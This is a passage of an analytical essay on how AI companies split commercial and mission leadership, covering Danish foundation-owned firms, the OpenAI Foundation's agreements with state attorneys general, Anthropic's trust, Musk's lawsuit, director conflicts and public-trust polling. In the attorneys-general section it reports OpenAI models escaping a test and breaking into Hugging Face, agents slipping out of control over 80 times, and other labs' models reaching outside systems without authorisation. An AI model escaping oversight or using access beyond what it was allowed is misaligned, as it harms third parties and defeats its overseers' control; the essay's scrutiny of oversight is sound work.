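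The first half of that advice is also useful for permanent pairs. Suppose a theatre's artistic director wants to stage a musical that costs £400,000, and the managing director thinks the theatre can afford £300,000. If they have agreed that the managing director sets the budget and the artistic director chooses any production within it, the artistic director can find a cheaper production or ask the board for more money. If they haven't, each can reasonably claim the decision, and it may go to whoever signs the first contract.

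Two leaders who share power also need a rule for deciding when neither gives way. In a theatre, opening night forces a decision, and both executives want the show to open. Two executives who disagree about releasing an AI model have no such shared goal, and a deadlock between them, like a tied board vote, helps whoever can act alone.

Equal rank also depends on who can dismiss whom, and at the Guardian different boards appoint the editor and the chief executive.

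### What could carry over to AI companies

Danish evidence suggests that overseers without a financial stake need not ruin a business. The average foundation director in Hansmann and Thomsen's data earned about $13,600 a year, roughly a third of what directors of ordinary listed companies earned, and held no shares. Their companies did about as well as others. Anthropic's trustees also have no stake in the company, so that part of its design has a fairly good precedent.

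Hansmann and Thomsen think foundation directors do well partly because they see themselves as heirs to a founder who wanted the company to prosper. That reason may not apply as easily to Anthropic. Its founders are alive, work at the company and hold most of its general votes, so the trustees can hardly inherit the founders' role yet. The trustees' purpose also differs from the directors', because the trustees may have to tell the company to earn less.

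For the same reason, an AI company should not maximise its distance score. Hansmann and Thomsen designed the score to capture how strongly a foundation's directors focus on the company's performance, especially its profits. Some of the features it counts, such as a public share price, could make a mission body less willing to stop a release. Board separation is a better candidate to copy, since directors who don't run the company should find it easier to criticise its profits or its safety testing.

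A study that measures profit would count a mission body's success as a failure. If the overseers of an AI company with $20 billion in assets delayed a dangerous model at a cost of $400 million in profit, the company's return on assets would fall by two percentage points that year, nearly twice the gain associated with one more step of distance. The accounts would not show the harm that the delay prevented. Survival is a flawed measure for a similar reason, because a company that releases dangerous models and stays in business for 60 years counts as a success.

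The evidence on stock market listing is mixed. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than similar private ones, and invested less. They suspect that pressure from outside shareholders is the cause. Hansmann and Thomsen found that listed companies in their Danish sample earned far more than unlisted ones, but that listing made almost no difference after they adjusted for size, industry and the other features of distance. Neither result is strong evidence of how listing will affect Anthropic's mission, though the first is a reason to watch whether the company maintains its spending on long-term safety research.

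The need for outside money is probably the largest obstacle to applying these findings to AI companies. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership doesn't suit every company, because the company's cash flow must pay for much of its growth. No study has followed a large group of foundation-controlled companies that raised as much outside money as OpenAI and Anthropic.

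## Who can hold the mission side to account?

In Denmark, a government authority must consent before the Novo Nordisk Foundation can give up control of its drug company. In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for supervising charities, so the OpenAI Foundation answers chiefly to those of California and Delaware. No public official supervises Anthropic in this way, because the company is not a charity and its trust apparently isn't one either.

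### Why the public can't sue and a state can

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous to name, unlike the grandchildren named in a family trust, who can sue a trustee for wasting their money.

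American courts generally won't hear a case about a charity from someone whose only interest in it is one the whole public shares. If they did, a competitor could find one dissatisfied ChatGPT user to sue the OpenAI Foundation and tie it up in court for years, and money meant for medical research would go to lawyers. People with a closer connection, such as donors who attached conditions to their gifts, can sometimes sue.

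California law gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities and protecting their assets, including charities from other states that operate or hold assets in California. The Foundation is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of both states have grounds to oversee it.

An attorney general may also have reasons to be lenient. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the conditions of OpenAI's restructuring, opens with the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI will bring to the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into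 a surplus. Like the OpenAI Foundation, California gains when the company it supervises grows, but the state still sued OpenAI.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

The Foundation and the attorney general are the only parties to the memorandum, although many of the promises are about what the company will do. If the company breaks one, the state can blame the Foundation for failing to make it comply, which seems the right arrangement. But a deputy general counsel at one of the company's subsidiaries signed for the Foundation, which raises the question of who was advising the Foundation.

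The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that materially weakens its Class N rights (the source of its power to choose directors), or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware gets the same notice of the first three. The notice must include every material fact, such as the price a buyer is offering, and an incomplete notice does not start the 21 days. A complete notice sent at six in the evening on Monday 1 March counts as arriving on Tuesday, so the Foundation cannot consent before 23 March. California can also hire experts to study the proposal and charge the Foundation for the reasonable cost.

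That is longer than the five days' notice of major transactions that Anthropic's trust had in early 2026. But an attorney general who dislikes a proposal cannot veto it, and has three weeks to either change OpenAI's mind or go to court. Nobody has to notify the state before the company dismisses its chief executive or sells shares to the public, either. A change to the safety committee's authority requires "advance notice", with no minimum number of days.

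Senior company managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, while members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, who oversee them, must be available only twice a year. The Safety and Security Committee has no scheduled meetings with the state. According to Not For Private Gain, there is no public information about how often these meetings happen or what anyone says at them.

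The company's annual public report must demonstrate "progress toward its mission", which gives its writers little reason to dwell on setbacks. According to the memorandum, the yearly training for people on both boards exists to keep them loyal to the mission alone. This is odd because, on most matters, the company's directors also have a legal duty to consider shareholders' interests.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, and only the two parties can end it, by agreeing in writing. Its strongest deterrent may be that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If it had not, he could argue that he was free to object, though the restructuring would be hard to undo once the company had sold shares to the public.

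### What the attorneys general have done since

When the restructuring closed, Bonta said his office had secured concessions ensuring that OpenAI would prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Within nine months, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September 2026, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in early November that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

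California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. It accuses them of misleading the public about safeguards and of testing models they knew to be dangerous in an environment the models could escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident, and it answered the state's subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material. If that is accurate, the regular meetings did not give the state the information it needed, even though OpenAI had promised in the memorandum to provide "timely information about its operations".

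Both of the state's claims rest on laws that apply to any business. One forbids unfair or misleading practices, and the other forbids public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers a community. California could have sued over the memorandum or over the Foundation's duties as a charity. But in a case about the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, the state would have to show what the directors were weighing. Comparing OpenAI's public statements about monitoring with what its staff did is easier than that.

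The fines could be trivial, depending on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the Foundation and the company would owe $200,000 apiece. Counting every customer who read a misleading statement would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. A company of OpenAI's size has more reason to fear these remedies than the fines.

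Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable money that the attorney general also has to protect. But leaving the Foundation out of the lawsuit would have treated it as uninvolved, even though it was the overseer.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He said OpenAI had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, which supports his point about other labs. No court has ruled on the allegations.

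Other states are pursuing OpenAI mainly over how ChatGPT treats its users. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) described a joint subpoena in June, and by November at least eight states had sued. Those cases could be expensive, but they have little to do with how well the Foundation oversees the company.

### Shareholders who can sue, and what it costs to qualify

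Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of OpenAI Group or Anthropic over how they balance profit and public benefit only if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares on the day they sue. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less (Justia, *2023 Delaware Code*, 2023).

A stock market listing makes this far easier. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion around the time of Musk's trial, so 2 percent came to about $17 billion, which only a handful of investors could afford. Once OpenAI is listed, $2 million of stock will be enough, as it already is at Anthropic. A charity or a pension fund worried about safety could buy that much.

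Winning a lawsuit would be harder, because Delaware's test for balancing decisions is lenient. Shareholders who sue will also usually want more profit, and if courts heard many such cases, directors might become less willing to delay a model. The OpenAI Foundation has enough stock to sue, but nine of its 11 directors would be among the defendants, and it can replace the company's directors without going to court.

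The threshold applies only to claims about balancing. A shareholder does not need a 2 percent stake to sue a director for disloyalty, such as steering a contract to a business the director partly owns.

### Who could enforce the Anthropic trustees' duties

Anthropic's trustees are harder to hold to account because they run a purpose trust, which pursues an aim and has no named beneficiaries who could complain to a court. According to the 2023 account of the trust on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its stock for long enough. Those rights may have changed when Anthropic went public.

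If the rights to enforce the trustees' duties survive, they belong mostly to the people the trustees oversee. Such enforcement would restrain overzealous trustees far more than idle ones. If the trustees stopped reading the company's reports and kept re-electing the same directors without discussion, Anthropic's managers would have little reason to sue, and many shareholders would be content. If the trustees instead replaced three directors to delay a profitable model, both groups might go to court within days.

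A state attorney general might be able to step in if a court decided that the trust's purpose was charitable, but nobody seems to have tried. Public authorities can still investigate the company. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The commission can investigate whether Anthropic misled its customers, but it can't make the trustees pay attention.

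### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk came closer than any other private citizen to getting a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He had given OpenAI $38 million, and in 2024 he sued it, along with Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business on it. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

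Musk was an awkward advocate for the charity. OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor, because he had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit arm or by merging it into Tesla (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). His co-founders refused.

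The trial, in a federal court in Oakland, ended on 18 May 2026. Nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. The time limit is three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, so any harm had to fall after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. Musk said he had only grasped the full change in 2023, but the jury evidently thought he should have known sooner.

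So no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders wronged the charity. Time limits also work badly for this kind of case, because OpenAI changed in steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor would have had little harm to point to at the first step, and the deadline to sue would have passed by the time the harm was plain. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a claim, which is another reason the public depends on that office.

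Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal that reached that court in the summer was xAI's, in a separate trade secrets case.

The public still learned a lot from the trial, which OpenAI won. Kolter's account of two formal delays and Taylor's description of the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation came from sworn testimony. The two attorneys general may well know more about the Foundation's oversight, but they have kept most of it private.

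### Directors' outside interests

The case also made public a court filing about Altman's investments. *OpenAI Report Card* puts his stakes at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies that have done business with OpenAI. The largest is about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been in talks to sell OpenAI electricity.

If a director owns a fifth of a supplier and OpenAI overpays that supplier by $100 million, the director's share of the overpayment is $20 million. OpenAI's shareholders bear the cost, including the Foundation, which would lose $26 million on its 26 percent stake. The director might honestly believe the price was fair, which is why boards usually ask people with a stake to leave the room.

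Several other directors have ties to OpenAI's business. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. D'Angelo, who sits on the safety committee, owns shares in the chip maker Cerebras, as do Altman and Brockman. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. Customers have a weaker interest than suppliers, but they may still want the next model soon.

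The Cerebras holdings became public when the chip maker filed to sell its own shares. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, then wrote to Bonta calling them "evidence of self-dealing" and arguing that they triggered a California rule on charities' dealings with their own directors, ArcaMax reported. The letter claimed more than the evidence shows. Owning shares in a supplier creates a conflict of interest, but a director can handle it properly by disclosing it and staying out of the decision. Of the four people the letter named, only Altman and D'Angelo were directors when OpenAI signed the contract. Sutskever, also named, had left the board in 2023. The rule also concerns a charity's own transactions, and the buyer appears to have been the business that the charity controls.

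In the memorandum, OpenAI promised robust policies on conflicts of interest and a company board with an independent majority. But the company's board decides which of its own members are independent. It has nine directors, so at least five must be independent. Altman is not, because he is an employee. If the board also ruled out Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince because of these ties, only four independent directors would be left. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman and D'Angelo took part in the Cerebras decision.

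Avoiding such ties altogether may be impossible. People who know enough about AI to question OpenAI's managers often own shares in AI companies, and a board without such people might not understand the managers' answers.

### What a stock market listing adds

Before OpenAI can complete its planned IPO, it must publish a prospectus that describes significant dealings with its directors and executives. Such disclosure can be useful. For example, Anthropic first disclosed the limits on the trust's seventh board seat in its prospectus.

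EyesOnOpenAI wants the SEC to pause or condition the offering until OpenAI has explained how its charity's control could affect shareholders. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a commentary by two coalition members, warns that the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies with higher valuations. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the agency to look at Altman's business dealings, and a US House committee has opened its own investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

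Stock market rules exist to protect investors, whose questions differ from the public's. A company should warn buyers in its prospectus that the safety committee may delay a model and cost them money, but it need not disclose how often the committee considered a delay and decided against it.

### The coalitions that monitor OpenAI

Much of the public record on whether OpenAI keeps its promises comes from advocates. Lawyers and staff at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI wrote the latest review from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card* appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, which has more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic members. Both coalitions want OpenAI to change, so their claims need checking against the documents.

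Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review of 20 commitments holds up well. It rated five as compliant, eight as presumably compliant because nothing public suggested otherwise, one as partially compliant, and three as potentially noncompliant, including the mission-only rule. It couldn't yet judge the other three. It rated none as plainly broken, which is restrained for an opponent of the deal, and it cites the memorandum accurately. But the eight presumed compliant show how little outsiders can check, since the best evidence for them is that nobody has reported a breach.

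EyesOnOpenAI's material is less careful. *OpenAI Report Card* says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The relevant paragraph requires the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, and does not mention the committee. Bracy says the Foundation has sole authority over safety and security decisions, but the memorandum gives the Foundation's committee a right to approve or halt what the company does.

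*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) reports that the word disappeared from the mission statement in a tax form covering 2024. That change is real, but the legally binding mission is the one in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum left that mission in place, and Delaware's office described it in 2025 as including "safe development".

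The coalitions cannot compel anyone, so they work by getting officials interested. By July 2026, EyesOnOpenAI had used a public records request to establish that California was investigating OpenAI. By Bonta's account, the investigation began in about the spring of 2024, well before OpenAI announced the plan that the advocates opposed. That casts doubt on the claim in Bracy's headline that the coalition got California to intervene in the first place, though the advocates' pressure may still have made the state's terms stricter.

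### Who answers to whom

| Decision | Company | Who decides | Who inside can overrule them | Who outside can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | OpenAI | Altman or his designee | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | Attorneys general, in court |
| Release a model | Anthropic | Apparently the chief executive | The board | Regulators under general law, and shareholders with $2 million of stock |
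| Dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI | The company's board | The Foundation, by replacing directors | Nobody directly |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Anthropic | The board | The trust and the founders, each by replacing directors they choose | Nobody directly |
| Change the mission | OpenAI | The company, with the Foundation's written consent | The Foundation, by refusing | Attorneys general, who get 21 days' notice |
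| Change the mission | Anthropic | Probably the board and stockholders, with the founders casting 50.1 percent of the general vote | The trust, only through the directors it elects | Shareholders, in court |

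## Does dividing the roles increase public trust?

A judge can read the agreements that bind the OpenAI Foundation, but most people form their opinions of AI companies from much less information. They may recognise a chief executive or vaguely remember that OpenAI began as a charity. Dividing commercial and mission leadership could therefore win a company trust even if it doesn't make the company safer, and the public might not notice if it does.

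Polls and experiments can show whether people trust a company, but whether it deserves that trust depends on how it tests its models, whether it admits accidents, and whether anyone there has ever stopped a release that shouldn't have gone ahead. Evidence on those points comes from incident records, outside audits and sworn testimony. Christiano made outside verification the test for every AI developer. By that standard, a company deserves more trust for having a mission body only if that body changes something outsiders can check.

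### What a nonprofit label changes

Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner (2010), in *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent*, ran three experiments on how people judge an organisation when only its apparent legal form changes. In the first, 127 people recruited at Stanford University saw the same Mozilla shoulder bag. The web address at the top of the questionnaire ended in .org for half of them and .com for the other half.

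Participants then rated Mozilla on 40 traits, from 1 to 7. The .org group rated it higher on warmth (warm, kind and generous), 4.22 to 3.64. The .com group rated it more competent, 5.64 to 5.29. Most of the other traits showed no difference, though the .com version seemed greedier and the .org version needier. The cue was weak, since even the .org group mostly doubted that Mozilla was a nonprofit. The researchers told another 123 people outright that Mozilla was a nonprofit or a for-profit. The gaps in warmth and competence were about the same size, but both were only just statistically significant.

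The second experiment offered 125 people laptop bags from an online shop called World of Good, presented as either a for-profit or a nonprofit, with a recommendation from either the Detroit Free Press or the Wall Street Journal. With the Free Press recommendation, people were more willing to buy from the for-profit version, by 4.96 to 4.08. With one from the Journal, which people in a pretest had rated much more credible, they were more willing to buy from the nonprofit, by 4.75 to 3.92. How competent the shop seemed affected their willingness to buy, but how warm it seemed made no reliable difference. About half the participants answered the same questions a month later, and the pattern held.

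In the third experiment, 154 people from across the United States saw a fitness device and preferred to buy it from a for-profit by 4.78 to 3.17. The gap vanished among people who had just seen an advertisement for magazines such as *Fortune* and *Money*, supposedly because thoughts of money suggest competence. Other researchers need to replicate such a large effect from a few magazine titles before anyone relies on it. Aaker, Garbinsky and Vohs (2012) later studied how warmth and competence combine, but two of the three had worked on the original experiments.

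None of the participants in these experiments had to decide whether to trust an organisation with something dangerous. The experiments make it plausible that a nonprofit parent makes an AI company seem kinder but slightly less capable, and seeming less capable is a drawback for a body that has to judge safety tests. They also concern organisations that seemed to be either nonprofits or businesses, whereas OpenAI is a business controlled by a nonprofit.

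### What pollsters have asked

Gallup and Bentley University poll Americans every year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has the latest results, and Bentley's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the poll's wording. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, presents polling by Morning Consult, which sells this kind of tracking to companies. Internet Info Agency's *Survey* (2026) and TechSpot covered a poll of young adults that Generation Lab ran for CNBC. Echo Group (2026), a commercial firm, ran a small poll during Musk's trial against OpenAI.

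| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley University | US adults, 2026 | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27 percent said a lot or some |
| Morning Consult, in Laughlin | 1,048 US adults, 6 May 2026 | Which statements about US AI companies do you agree with? (paraphrased) | 12 percent agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy |
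| Morning Consult, in Laughlin | US adults, March and April 2026 | Do you trust this brand to do the right thing? (paraphrased) | OpenAI: 32 percent trust, 23 percent distrust. Anthropic: 17 and 9 percent |
| Generation Lab, in TechSpot and Internet Info Agency | 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, August 2026 | Do you trust this person to act responsibly on AI? Who should govern AI? (both paraphrased) | Altman 31 percent, Amodei 24 percent. Federal government 40 percent, independent expert body 36 percent, no regulation 8 percent |
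| Echo Group | 137 Americans, spring 2026 | "What's your main concern about this?" | Profits over safety 45 percent, concentrated power 35 percent |

Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, so respondents may be thinking of a bank or an employer, but the trend is still informative. Trust rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, when Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,007 adults, and then slipped back. Among people aged 18 to 29, it fell from 30 to 20 percent in one year.

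The 12 percent figure is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because people were choosing from a list of statements. Only 28 percent chose the opposite one, that untrustworthy people run the companies, so most chose neither. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the same report, Americans who thought AI companies could not be trusted to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who thought they could by 14 percentage points, yet more people trusted than distrusted OpenAI as a brand.

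If separate overseers increased public trust, people should trust Anthropic more than OpenAI, whose two boards share most of their members. Poll results are mixed. Among people with an opinion, about 65 percent trusted Anthropic and 58 percent trusted OpenAI, but 73 percent had no opinion of Anthropic. Axios (2026) reported that the Axios Harris Poll, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America, put Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th in May. But young adults in the CNBC poll trusted Altman more than Amodei. That poll seems to have given respondents little chance to answer "don't know", since 35 percent trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella and 65 percent distrusted him, and people who have never heard of Amodei have little reason to say they trust him.

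Anthropic's better scores may also have nothing to do with its trust. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and many more people probably noticed that than the election of a director. Many people have also never heard of Anthropic, so they can't be crediting it for its trustees. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a Caltech survey of 2,187 registered voters, which YouGov carried out in March. In it, 74 percent had heard of OpenAI and 47 percent of Anthropic, while only 1.8 percent claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had made up.

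The result on who should govern AI is harder to apply. The 36 percent who wanted an independent expert body may like overseers without a financial stake, but they probably weren't imagining that the company's founders would help choose the body's first members.

Echo Group's poll came closest to asking about OpenAI's restructuring, but it is weak evidence. Its sample of 137 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if the firm had chosen them at random. The firm also worded the question as if everyone had a concern, and did not ask people to compare structures.

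### How to test a divided structure

None of these pollsters or experimenters described a company with separate commercial and mission leaders and asked people whether they trusted it more. Researchers could do that fairly cheaply. They would invent an AI company, give every participant the same account of its products and one past accident, and randomly assign each person one of four descriptions:

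- The chief executive answers for both the business and the mission.
- A head of mission advises the chief executive, who can dismiss them.
- A separate mission body shares most of its directors with the company.
- A separate mission body has its own members and can stop a release.

Each participant would rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the company to delay a dangerous model, how competent it seemed, and how much government regulation it needed. The most useful comparison would be between the head of mission whom the chief executive can dismiss and the separate body that can stop a release. If both raised trust equally, people would be responding to the existence of a mission leader rather than to the leader's power.

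The study would need more people than the Mozilla experiment had. By a common rule of thumb, the number needed in each group is 16 times the square of the ratings' standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary), divided by the square of the difference to be detected. If the standard deviation is about 1 point, as it was in the Mozilla experiment, detecting a difference of 0.35 points takes about 130 people per description, or 520 in all. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 2,100 in all, roughly as many as answered the Caltech survey. The researchers could then tell some participants that the mission leader had publicly opposed a release, and ask everyone the same questions again.

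### People who follow the companies closely

Many nonprofit leaders distrust the OpenAI Foundation, whose structure they know better than most of the public does. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead EyesOnOpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compared it unfavourably with the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. Those insurers had to transfer their charitable assets to independent institutions, such as the California Endowment, before they could become for-profit companies.

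That precedent supports the critics less than it seems to. The health foundations are independent because they have money and no role in running the insurers. OpenAI proposed something similar in December 2024, and many of the same critics objected that the nonprofit would lose control of the company. A foundation that does not have to oversee a company can stay independent of it much more easily.

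Some of the leaders' doubts concern grants, not safety. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it does not have to pay out 5 percent of its assets a year, as most large foundations must. Five percent of its January 2026 valuation of $130 billion would have been $6.5 billion. Its first large round of grants came to $40.5 million, which Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called embarrassingly small. Organisations that hope for grants have an interest in that argument, though it is a fair one. OpenAI also damaged its standing during its litigation with Musk by subpoenaing nonprofit critics to look for links to him. But one member of the coalition, PICO California, received $450,000 with no unusual limits on its advocacy and said it would keep pressing the Foundation.

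Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) recounts a November interview on the podcast Decoder with Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Toner said she would "of course" vote the same way again. She also said that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people and more points of view.

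Arithmetic partly supports her. Suppose any one person has a 20 percent chance of failing to act when a model is dangerous. A company that relies on one person then fails 20 percent of the time, while a company that relies on a majority of five people who judge independently fails about 6 percent of the time. But if all five depend on the chief executive for their information, one misleading briefing can cause them all to fail, and the failure rate rises back towards 20 percent. Trustees who choose their own successors may also make the same mistakes as one another. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on Anthropic's five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though relying on one person is a bigger gamble.

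Investors tend to worry that overseers will act too readily. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman, explaining in May 2025 why OpenAI would not become a fully normal company, said raising money would "maybe be easier" if it were one. Investors were probably glad that Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss its chief executive, but this limit worries people who want the trust to be strong. A company therefore can't expect one set of rules to win over both groups.

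The companies argue that their structures earn trust because the mission and the business support each other. Taylor argues that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares will be worth and the more it can give away. That is a good reason to expect generous grants, but it gives the public no reason to expect OpenAI to delay a dangerous release.

The access OpenAI has given outsiders is a better argument. It let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In September Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. This is close to the evidence Christiano asked for, and a company could provide it without dividing its leadership. A mission body could help by keeping that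 access open when the findings are embarrassing.

### Reassurance without power

The World of Good experiment suggests how a company might gain trust it has not earned. The shop and its bags were the same in every version, but a credible newspaper's name made the nonprofit seem more competent and its products more attractive. Appointing a former central banker or a respected scientist to a mission body might have a similar effect on people who never ask what the body can do. This is a guess from one experiment about shopping, but it is a reason to ask what powers a mission body has before looking at who sits on it.

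Few members of the public seem falsely reassured now. In the Morning Consult poll, only 13 percent agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products do. False reassurance is a bigger concern among lawmakers and regulators, because they read governance documents and act on them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring partly because of the safety committee's powers. Not For Private Gain has since reported early warning signs that the nonprofit is overseeing the company less closely than those agreements intended. A weak mission body could do more harm than none if a legislature postponed a safety law because each large company already had such a body.

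Toner and her former fellow director Tasha McCauley warned against this reliance in 2024, writing that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice" even with every advantage, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Their experience is relevant but doesn't prove that every such body will fail, since their board lacked several of the present committee's protections.

A mission leader without a veto can still be useful, and the company can limit false reassurance by stating plainly what the post cannot do, as Anthropic's prospectus does for the company's trust. A company that creates such a post to improve its image also takes a risk, because people notice if the post is later cut. A commentary published by The Fletcher School cites the disbanding of OpenAI's mission alignment team as one sign that the company puts profit above safety.

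### When leaders disagree in public

Open conflict can lower trust in both leaders. If a mission leader says a model is dangerous and the chief executive says it is safe, a customer may conclude that one of them is incompetent or lying, without knowing which leader it is. Altman's 2023 dismissal was worse, because the directors announced it without giving an example of what he had done. Toner described several examples publicly only the following May.

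A mission body that never disagrees in public gives people little reason to believe in it. Suppose someone thinks a company's mission body is equally likely to be effective or decorative. An effective body has a 30 percent chance of publicly opposing a release in a given year, and a decorative one has a 2 percent chance. After a public objection, this person should think it about 94 percent likely that the body is effective. After a quiet year, the figure falls only from 50 to 42 percent. An objection can therefore raise trust in the body a great deal, though it may also make people more worried about the company's models. A quiet year lowers trust by much less, but several in a row add up.

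Conflict does the most damage when nobody can establish the facts, as in the dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. The company said publicly that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or working with outside researchers. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

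They wrote to the committee because it is responsible for overseeing safety. It cannot reinstate them, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, but it could review the evidence and publish a short finding. Outsiders would learn something from the finding whichever side it favoured, provided they believed the committee had reached it without the company's help.
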